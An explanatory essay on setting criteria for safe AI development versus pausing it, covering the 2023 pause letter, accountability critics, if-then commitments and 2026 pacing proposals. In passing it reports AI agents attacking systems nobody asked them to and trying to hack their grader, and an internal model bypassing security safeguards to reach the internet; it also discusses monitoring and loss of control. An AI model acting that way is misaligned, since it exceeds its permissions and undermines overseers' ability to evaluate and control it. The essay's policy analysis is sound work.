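# Setting criteria for safe and successful AI development in advance, as an alternative to a pause

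## What an advance criterion is, and how it differs from a pause

An advance criterion is a condition that people set before they know the result, defining what will count as safe or successful AI development and what follows if a system falls short. A pause, or moratorium, halts a defined class of AI development whether or not anyone has shown a particular system to be dangerous. With a criterion, a developer stops when a system fails, whereas a pause stops every developer in the defined class at once, and the argument about what would justify resuming may come later.

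### The 2023 letter

The current dispute dates from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

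The pause that FLI requested was narrower than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that AI research in general could continue, that existing products could stay on the market, and that only a very small group of companies were able to train systems of the size in question.

The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited and overseen by outside experts, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". So they did want criteria, but they wanted the halt first. The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. Biologists had stopped certain experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference they decided which experiments to prohibit and what rules would let the others proceed. The institute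 conceded that the work it proposed for AI would take longer than six months. The proposal therefore set a minimum length for the halt without knowing how long the work would take. Later advocates of a pause have tried to address this problem with exit conditions, which state what must be true before the halt may end.

Critics objected to this order from two sides. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, replied that research should continue while the field became more transparent and accountable and wrote guidelines for deploying AI systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea of pausing "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Eliezer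 Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, refused to sign for the opposite reason, arguing in TIME on 29 March 2023 that the letter asked for too little. He added that the key thresholds beyond human-level intelligence may not be obvious and cannot be calculated in advance. The dispute about order is therefore partly about whether anyone can write the criteria yet, because if Yudkowsky is right, a plan to write them first would fail, and six months of protocol-writing would probably have failed too.

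An advance criterion and a pause can also differ in what they allow while nobody can tell whether a planned system is dangerous. A pause prevents the developer from building it, whereas a rule of the form "stop if it fails the test" lets the developer go ahead. But some criteria work as pauses. If a rule forbids training a larger model without first producing evidence that it will be safe, and no one knows how to produce such evidence, then no one may train a larger model.

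A pause also needs definitions. When people objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning, the institute answered that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply above some threshold, which it did not specify.

### The six parts of a criterion

A usable criterion has six parts: a property that people care about, a measure of that property, a threshold on the measure, a standard of evidence, a judge, and a consequence of failing. A braking test for a car has all six. The figures in the table are illustrative, and the right-hand column shows the same analysis for a familiar kind of sentence.

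| Part | A braking test | "The model must be safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The car can stop in an emergency | "Safe", but from which harm? |
| Measure | Metres travelled after the driver brakes at 100 km/h on a dry, level road | Missing |
| Threshold | 40 metres | Missing |
| Standard of evidence | Ten stops out of ten, with three cars picked at random from the factory | Missing |
| Judge | A testing body independent of the manufacturer | Missing |
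| Consequence of failing | The manufacturer may not sell the car until a corrected version passes | Missing; "must" hints at one |

A measure never fully captures the property it stands for. An inspector can learn little about braking on ice from stopping distances on dry asphalt, and an engineer who designs for the test may end up with a car that is mainly good at the test. Setting the threshold requires a value judgement. Physics determines how far the car travels, but not whether the limit should be 40 metres or 35, and whoever picks the number is in effect declaring how many collisions are acceptable. The probability and size of harm that a decision-maker will accept is usually called risk tolerance. The standard of evidence determines how sure the judge must be and who loses when the results are unclear. For example, someone must decide in advance whether a car passes if nine stops out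 of ten are under 40 metres. Without a consequence, the criterion only describes the car, and a manufacturer who learns that it needs 43 metres to stop can still sell it.

An advance criterion is set before the result is known. If a manufacturer measures a car's stopping distance at 43 metres and then sets the limit at 45, there is a threshold, but the car could not have failed to meet it.

"The model must be safe" names a property and almost nothing else, and "safe" covers several properties. Protecting against a model that insults its users, one that helps a stranger make a pathogen, and one that evades its developer's control would require different measurements and probably different judges. The 2023 letter's phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" is more specific because it sets a standard of evidence, borrowed from the criminal courts, and the independent outside experts could serve as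 judges. The signatories planned for the laboratories and experts to work out the measure and the threshold during the halt.

More recent and much longer documents have similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed. It found that OpenAI had developed the structural elements, above all preemption (federal law overriding state law), far more fully than the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the assessing institutions, which are the second, third and fifth parts. OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability that November, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* relays a similar complaint that the company did not say where the first limit lies, who would verify it or what the penalty would be. Such gaps are arguably normal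 in an early draft, but until someone fills them, two developers can both endorse the text and still disagree about whether a given model passes.

### Safety and success

The braking test is a criterion of safety because it keeps a harm below a stated level. A criterion of success requires that a system does what it is for and that people are better off as a result. A system can meet either criterion without meeting the other. A car that cannot go faster than walking pace will pass any braking test but is useless for getting to work, while a car that thousands of people happily drive to work may have a fuel tank that catches fire in a rear-end collision. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request will do hardly any harm through its answers, but it will do no good either. A model that excels at finding flaws in software is as useful to a thief as to the bank that wants to repair them.

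The 2023 letter's signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once there was well-justified confidence that the effects would be positive (a success condition) and the risks manageable (a safety condition).

Elmore and De Simone, who run the advocacy group PauseAI US, call solving the alignment problem (getting AI to act in line with human interests) "necessary but not sufficient" for resuming work on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. They describe a scenario in which people defer to an aligned superintelligence when they write laws and plan for the future, and grow dependent on it until it makes all the large decisions. Everyone is alive and perhaps happy, but humanity has become "a domesticated species". A test for deaths or sabotage would not detect this problem. Before development resumes, they therefore also want plans for mass job loss, institutions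 with guardrails that people have strong reason to trust, and broad consent through something like a global referendum.

A reader may accept the point and still wonder who would judge some of these conditions. For example, the list also includes a cultural shift toward deeper thinking about the future, which is missing most of the same parts as "the model must be safe".

Success is harder to specify for AI than for cars. A car is for driving, but people can use a general-purpose model for many tasks, most of which its developer did not choose, so it has no single purpose to be scored against. Safety failures also have different consequences from failures of usefulness. If an ordinary product isn't useful, its maker loses money and nobody demands a moratorium, whereas an unsafe product may hurt people who never bought it. A halt is therefore a natural response to a failed safety criterion,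 but an odd response to a failed success criterion unless the disappointing outcome would be very hard to reverse, as Elmore and De Simone fear.

### The stages at which a rule can apply

Some of the risk from an AI model arises before its public release, whereas a car does no harm while it waits for inspection. Developers make and use models in stages, so a rule has to apply at a particular stage.

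In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers a large amount of text and other data, and a large computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of data. This is the most expensive and longest stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Engineers do not choose the resulting abilities one by one. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of predictive skill. A rule at this stage is early enough to prevent a dangerous model from existing, but whoever applies the rule has no finished model to test and must rely on the size of the planned run, forecasts, or the behaviour of the previous model. The halt that the 2023 signatories wanted was a rule of this kind.

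Later training turns the predictor into something people can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence* describes two forms of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. One bases the reward on human feedback, which suits messy problems but does not scale as well. The other works best on tasks with clearly right and wrong answers.

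In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi looked at OpenAI's record of its models' predictive skill and saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and from the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If he is right, a limit on pretraining skill alone would have allowed almost all of that progress. The boundary between pretraining and later training is also hard to define in a rule, and Pachocki himself has questioned whether they are separate stages.

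Evaluation is the testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, and it provides most of the evidence for any criterion. Developers test throughout, though diagrams tend to show evaluation as a step between training and use. Testing can itself cause damage. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, as Amodei recounts it, a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader scoring them.

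The next stage is deployment inside the company, when staff use the model on the firm's own code and research, including research toward the next model, but nobody outside can use it. Public release is the last and most visible stage, which makes it the easiest place to attach a rule. But a rule that applies only at release doesn't cover the earlier stages. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training in September 2026 after an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. A test at release would have come too late to catch this. This is why Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026, as summarized in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, has companies assess risks before they train an advanced model and again before they use it internally.

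### From the letter to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause was dated 22 March 2023 and became public a week later. The six months ended that September without a halt, but by then the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law and the US Congress had held hearings, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Over the following years Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would oblige the developer to add safeguards. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement with no time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for doing it. In June 2026 OpenAI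 proposed its regulatory framework, and eight days later Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside an essay by Amodei. In July, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, or control how fast it advances. In September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 23 September lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. On 30 November Amodei's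 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause and outlined a law with speed limits. Hours later *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's leaders, proposed limits that could rise as safeguards improve. The next day Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown.

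## The case for defining success instead of halting research

Sasha Luccioni, who then led Hugging Face's work on AI and climate, gave the most direct of these answers to the 2023 letter in a WIRED essay that April, *The Call to Halt 'Dangerous' AI Research Ignores a Simple Truth*. In effect, she proposed setting criteria in advance without a halt. She asked for transparency and accountability, and wanted people to define clearly what counts as success for AI now, instead of dwelling on how it may fail in the future.

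### Luccioni's premises

Luccioni begins with harms that AI is already causing, because people can measure them. In her TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, she discussed the energy that models use, developers' unauthorized use of artists' and authors' work, and bias. She helped create CodeCarbon, a program that estimates the carbon emissions from running code, and then worked on a rating for AI models like the energy labels on appliances. As she explained in TRT World's *Why are climate experts warning about AI?*, she can give one model an A+ and another a D for a specific task. Each rating has to be for a specific task because nobody can rate a model's efficiency without knowing what it is doing. She also needs access to the models, and Google and OpenAI were reluctant to let her rate their commercial ones. People can therefore measure present harms only if companies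 cooperate or the law makes them, which is why Luccioni puts transparency before other legislation.

She also thinks that talking about future harms is itself harmful. When the heads of AI companies warned in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, she said in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* that they were drawing attention away from data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce. She may be right about that effect, but the warning could still be true even if it was convenient for the companies.

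Luccioni thought the halt would be hard to enforce, and in Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* she called it "very vague and ineffective". The letter's lack of a computing threshold supports the charge of vagueness. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), pointed out that the signatories wanted to stop models more powerful than GPT-4 while ignoring the many concerns about GPT-4 itself. Her objection seems stronger, because the harms Luccioni listed would have continued even if every laboratory had fully complied with the letter.

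The enforcement objection is weaker, because accountability is hard to enforce too. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who supervised Luccioni's postdoctoral work, signed the letter. That autumn, he and Daniel Privitera, the head of a centre on AI risk, suggested in TIME that governments track the chips that large training runs need and license the laboratories that carry them out. An inspector may well find it easier to detect 20,000 chips in use than to obtain a company's training data.

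Luccioni also argues that the tools for accountability already exist. Before the letter, researchers had proposed datasheets, which record how a dataset was collected and what biases it contains, and model cards, which record how a model behaves. O'Reilly's *Pause AI?* added audits of a system's outputs and monitoring after release, but called datasheets and model cards "only a starting point". A developer with something to hide can also decline to write them, so Luccioni suggested requiring more transparency about training data and capabilities, or passing laws on where and when people may use language models.

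### Other replies that favoured accountability

The letter's drafters cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, in support of their case. Its co-author Emily Bender complained that they had misused it, because the risks she had written about came from concentrated power and oppressive uses, not from AI that was too powerful. On 31 March 2023 DAIR (2023) published a reply by Bender and her co-authors. They agreed with the letter on some points, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but they wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, take responsibility for their products' outputs, and stop exploiting workers. They also asked who gets to define success, which Luccioni's slogan leaves open. They wanted the people whom AI affects most to have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken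 and workers traumatized by filtering the models' outputs, rather than leaving the decision to technology executives or to academics who depend on the industry's money.

IBM's Montgomery and Rossi opposed a pause for different reasons in *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*. They asked governments to avoid regulating AI broadly "at the technology level" and to put the strictest rules on the uses with the highest risk of harm to society. Otherwise, they relied heavily on companies' own ethics boards, such as IBM's. IBM was developing AI for particular business domains, so rules on uses would probably have burdened it less than they would the maker of an open-ended chatbot.

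These critics all opposed a halt but agreed on little about what to do instead. DAIR's disclosure rule conflicts with Montgomery and Rossi's proposal because it would apply to a language model regardless of how it was used, which is the kind of regulation they wanted to avoid. The O'Reilly columnist wanted accountability and large penalties but did not trust American legislatures to write good rules, so it is unclear who would impose the penalties.

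Bengio also wanted audits, and told reporters that governments and other governing bodies needed the six months to understand, audit and verify AI systems. He and Luccioni disagreed about whether auditors could catch up while developers kept working.

### A worked example: looking for skin cancer

The 2023 replies contain more of the ingredients of a criterion than finished criteria with numbers in them. For a tool with a single job, though, it is not hard to write one. Suppose a hospital wants family doctors to use a program that examines photographs of suspicious moles and decides who should see a specialist. All the numbers here are invented. Before the trial, the hospital sets these conditions:

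- The tool is right about at least 90% of all patients.
- It misses no more than 10% of melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer), both overall and in each group of patients.
- In no group does it miss a larger share than doctors miss without it.
- The trial includes at least 50 melanomas in each group, and an outside laboratory runs it.
- The maker publishes where its training photographs came from and how many show each skin tone.
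- A patient whom the tool clears can ask for a specialist's opinion within two weeks.
- If the tool fails for one group, doctors may not use it for that group until a new version passes.

The laboratory tests the tool on 10,000 patients. Doctors judge the same patients without seeing the tool's answers. Biopsies and a year of follow-up show who had melanoma.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | All patients |
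|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Melanomas | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Melanomas the tool missed | 27 (6%) | 15 (30%) | 42 (8.4%) |
| Melanomas the doctors missed | 54 (12%) | 9 (18%) | 63 (12.6%) |
| Healthy patients the tool referred | 855 (10%) | 95 (10%) | 950 (10%) |
| Healthy patients the doctors referred | 1,710 (20%) | 190 (20%) | 1,900 (20%) |

The tool correctly classifies 9,008 patients, or 90.1%, compared with 80.4% for the doctors. It also meets the overall limit on missed melanomas, so a hospital that looked only at the last column would buy it. But among patients with darker skin it misses 30% of melanomas, three times the limit and much worse than the doctors. The overall rate stays within the limit because only a tenth of the melanomas are in that group. With a 6% miss rate in the larger group, the rate in the smaller one could reach 46% before the overall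 figure went above 10%. Accuracy is an even worse guide than the overall miss rate, because only 5% of these patients have melanoma and a program that cleared everybody would be right 95% of the time.

Under the last condition, doctors use the tool for patients with lighter skin and rely on their own judgement for the others. In a group like this one, they would miss 36 melanomas (27 plus 9), compared with 42 if they used the tool for everyone and 63 if they used it for no one. This is a good argument for criteria that apply to a particular use, because the hospital can accept the tool where it works. The arrangement still does nothing for patients with darker skin, and a maker that has already sold its tool has less reason to fix it. A hospital could reasonably set a stricter consequence and refuse the tool until it works for everybody.

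The minimum of 50 melanomas reduces the chance that a tool with too high a miss rate will pass by luck. Suppose the tool's true miss rate in a group were 20%, twice the limit. In a trial with only ten melanomas in that group, it would have a better than one-in-three chance of passing by missing at most one. With 50 melanomas, the chance falls to about one in twenty.

The published record might show that 3% of the training photographs were of darker skin, which would suggest both a cause and a remedy. The right of appeal is less useful here than in the O'Reilly columnist's example of a person jailed because of a mistaken face match, whose case should lead to a quick release, a corrected record and penalties for those responsible. That person knows that something has gone wrong, whereas a patient with a missed melanoma goes home relieved and has no reason to appeal. The hospital therefore has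 to keep checking on patients after it adopts the tool. It would have to do so anyway, because a model's performance tends to get worse as conditions change.

A hiring tool would be harder to judge than a program that checks moles for cancer. A biopsy eventually shows whether the program was wrong, but an employer rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

### Models with no single purpose

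Almost every condition in the example depends on the tool having one job. With a general-purpose model, it is unclear whose error rates to count or what current practice to compare them with. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call part of this problem "generality debt". Developers use a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work grows. They cite the complaint that engineers can hardly test a system under standard operating conditions if its maker advertises it for any environment. They recommend many specific goals in place of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

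They also give an example of how specific goals can go wrong. According to reporting they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This criterion of success has a clear measure and threshold, but a company could meet it while leaving most people worse off.

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker make a similar argument in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2025). They argue that benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) cannot establish whether a model suits a given purpose and setting. They want applied research to start from well-defined goals for each application, and they think people who do this will often find that they don't need a huge model. In one study they cite, a simple statistical method predicted seizure outcomes for epilepsy patients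 as well as deep learning did. However, their health examples are mostly narrow prediction problems, so they are less useful to someone who wants an assistant for many different tasks.

A defender of Luccioni's approach can reply that criteria should apply to uses, not models, as Montgomery and Rossi proposed. If the hospital wants to examine moles with a general-purpose model, it can run the same trial on that model, with the same groups and limits, and ignore the model's other abilities. This reply works only where an institution, such as a hospital or an employer, stands between the model and the person affected. If someone photographs a mole at home and asks a chatbot about it, nobody has declared that use or tested the chatbot for it.

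Rules on how AI is used also put the work of ensuring safety on people who may be unable to do it. A small company that builds a medical product on somebody else's model may find a fault in the model but be unable to fix it. Bengio and Privitera thought that a three-person start-up should not have to deal with safety problems in the technology its product is built on. They wanted governments to ensure that the large developers' models were safe, unbiased and reliable, which requires some criteria for the models themselves.

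### Harms that have not happened yet

The hospital can set a limit on missed melanomas because doctors have seen many melanomas. Nobody can run such a trial for a harm that has never occurred, and if the harm would be irreversible, an appeal afterwards would not help. The O'Reilly columnist answered that attending to present justice and fairness will solve most long-term problems, since a system that embodies human values won't turn against people. This assumes that developers know how to give a powerful system those values. They would learn little about whether a system was evading their control by auditing its error rates by group.

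Bengio and Privitera wanted to address both present and future harms. They wanted outside experts to test models for bias, privacy violations, false statements and dangerous capabilities. They also thought a temporary slowdown or pause in some types of development might become necessary. Their approach is a better answer to people who fear a catastrophe, since it allows action before anyone has been hurt.

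Some of the feared harms have become less hypothetical since 2023. Castro's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (December 2025) argued against a ban on the ground that current AI systems were tools, not autonomous threats, and recommended monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI said that its models had found and exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The agents were in a test and no customer was using them, so a criterion for uses would not have applied. The monitoring Castro proposed would have recorded the attack after it happened.

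This case is evidence against limiting criteria to declared uses, but it hardly counts against holding developers accountable, and in some ways it supports doing so. The attack had an identifiable victim and an identifiable company behind it, and DAIR's principle that builders must answer for their products' outputs fits it well. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who called some of the 2023 letter's questions nonsense, had listed information security among the present harms he said the letter would distract people from.

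### What Luccioni and her allies have argued since

By 2025 Luccioni herself had endorsed a limit on development. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, defines five levels of autonomy according to who controls what a program does. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on the program's next step. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then which functions to run, then whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. At the fifth, the agent can create security breaches that they did not foresee.

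This is much closer to a pause than anything in Luccioni's 2023 remarks, though it covers a type of design rather than a size of training run. Mitchell and colleagues argue for it more from reasoning than from counts of accidents. They collected product descriptions, surveys and research on agents, and worked out how autonomy would affect 14 values such as privacy and safety. They object to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level, so it is unclear whether they would object to an agent that programs inside a sealed computer. They also ask for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits, so at least for these systems, some of the tools for accountability do not exist yet.

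Luccioni's main demand has not changed. Three years after her essay, companies still do not disclose enough for her to measure AI's environmental impact, one of the present harms she knows best. In 2026 she left Hugging Face and co-founded the Sustainable AI Group, which advises companies on that impact. She acknowledged in BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture* that some large technology companies had become better at disclosing environmental information, but said that the industry still lacked clear standards. A company's dashboard may show how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) a team has used, but not how much electricity. In an August 2026 talk and interview, she said of AI's global environmental impact, "We just don't know," and called the lack of corporate accountability "the real danger," according to Maui News'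 *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026).

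## The case for thresholds that must be met before going further

Rules on how people use AI would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. An if-then commitment, a promise that "if a model can do X, we will not go on until safeguard Y is in place", can cover such a case because it applies to what a model can do, whoever is using it. Developers can make this promise long before any model can do X, even if they think no model will ever be able to.

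### One threshold from start to finish

To make a complete commitment, a developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, decides when to test, and specifies the required safeguards. If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are in place, the developer stops until they are.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological weapons in roughly this way. OpenAI was still rating models on the framework's scale in late 2026, when, according to Diario TI, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement.

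OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in producing a known threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the same people could have done with the tools available in 2021, because search engines and libraries already provide some help. A model reaches Critical if, for example, an expert could use it to create a highly dangerous new threat.

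OpenAI tests each new frontier model before release. It cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so it uses substitutes, such as questions about why a virology experiment has gone wrong or about practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down. A model that answers them well may still be little help to a novice with no laboratory experience, so a high score leaves some doubt about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

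Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must not release it until the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A group of OpenAI's own staff reviews the tests and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model.

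In July 2025 OpenAI applied this rule to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but it treated the model as High as a precaution. Before releasing the product, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two monitors. A fast one picked out conversations about biology, and a slower one checked whether the answers were dangerous.

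Outsiders saw no pause because the safeguards were ready by the launch. An if-then commitment leads to a halt only when work on the safeguards runs late. The rule for the Critical level is stricter, because OpenAI would have to stop developing the model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The April 2025 version did not specify them, so it defined what would trigger the halt but not what would end it.

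### How the commitments spread

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. The company borrowed the idea of graded levels from biology laboratories, which use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. It promised to test for the next level's dangerous abilities at least every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model (the amount of computation, adjusted for better training methods) had quadrupled. It planned to design the tests to give warning while a model still had only about a sixth of the effective computing power needed to reach the real threshold. If its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would pause training or delay release.

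Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

That September Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get this help from it. He saw such commitments as a way to prepare for serious risks without slowing down AI that does not yet pose them. People who disagree about how soon the dangerous ability will arrive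 can still agree on what to do when it does. This is probably the idea's greatest political advantage, since a pause requires them to agree that the danger is close enough to act on now.

### When one company's failed test stops the others

If a company keeps a promise to stop until it meets a threshold, its competitors can still continue. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI allowed for this in 2025 by reserving the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

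Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had already suggested another answer in September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described a scheme in which one developer's failed test also stops others. It has five steps, which are easiest to follow with three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar:

1. Alder tests its newest model for dangerous abilities and finds that it gives correct, detailed help with making a pathogen.
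2. Alder stops training and fine-tuning the model. It also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to any that it has already released, and holds back related research.
3. Alder notifies the others. Birch is halfway through training a model of similar size and design, so it stops too. Cedar only makes small translation models and carries on.
4. Alder isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
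5. Alder and Birch resume when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alder cannot restrict access to a model that anyone can download, so Alaga and Schuett think participants should not open-source frontier models. They also pass on the advice that developers should plan other work for the computers that a halt would leave idle, and avoid promising release dates.

Unlike a general moratorium, the authors' scheme requires no one to stop until a model fails to meet a threshold. The authors consider a halt so intrusive that it may be appropriate only where remedies after the event would not be enough. A pathogen would meet that condition, but the biased hiring tool that worried Luccioni's allies might not.

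Two definitions remain open, and together they determine how many companies stop and how often. The first is the level of danger at which a model fails. If it is too low, the field keeps halting for little reason, and if it is too high, a dangerous model gets through. The second is what makes two models "similar", which could depend on their size, architecture, training data or computing power. In the example, Birch's lawyers would probably dispute this definition.

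Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts somewhat or strongly agreed that developers of very general AI should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Respondents could each interpret "sufficiently" differently, so the result shows support for the principle but not for any particular threshold.

The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor that tests several companies' models, or law. An agreement among competitors to stop work may break antitrust law. A shared auditor could reduce this risk because the companies would not have to deal directly with each other.

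The scheme reduces the competitive disadvantage of honest testing. Otherwise, Birch can overtake Alder while Alder repairs its model, so Alder has a reason not to look too hard for faults. Under the scheme, Birch has to wait as well. But Birch then has a reason to hope that Alder doesn't look, and a company that has fallen behind may welcome a failure of the leader's model. Outside testers and the proposed whistleblower protections would reduce both problems.

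### OpenAI's limits on AI relative to people

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the idea of limiting how much frontier AI capability could grow each year. It also suggested that an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, inspect projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. Companies would need no licences or audits for projects below the threshold.

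The 30 November 2026 statement by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman is based on two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

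Only the second principle is an ordinary if-then commitment. The first is there because, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains, even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. A model could therefore pass every safety test and still exceed the limit. Elmore and De Simone express a similar fear when they picture humanity as a domesticated species, but they conclude that development should stop.

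Altman had already said at the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, together with other evaluations to decide when a model has reached a threshold. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how far people can tell what a model is doing and why. This follows Pachocki's proposal, earlier that month, to make crossing each common limit depend on "a certain concrete milestone" in monitoring (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

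Monitorability is a sensible place to start because it has been getting worse. Developers now read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. If he is right, a developer that simply keeps going will lose some of the evidence it needs for later safety decisions.

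Neither Pachocki's milestone nor OpenAI's first threshold has a number yet. With invented figures, a complete criterion might work as follows. Testers set up 200 tasks in which a model will do something forbidden, such as copying a password, and mix them in with thousands of ordinary tasks. The developer passes if its monitors catch at least 190 of them. If the developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and misbehave in one out of every 100,000, they would misbehave ten times a day, and monitors that catch 95% of cases would still miss about one every two days. Whether people should accept that depends on whether the agents are booking flights or running the company's servers.

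Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI also leaves open what the first limit would be, who would judge whether it had been broken, and what the penalty would be. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot. They matter even more for a limit that can rise, because unless the developers agree in advance on what must be true before they raise it, they may raise it whenever someone has a better model to sell.

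### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his essay a few hours earlier. He proposed using the law, whereas OpenAI had relied on agreement within the industry. His proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

His first principle is risk assessment before training and internal use. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

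The second is testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions.

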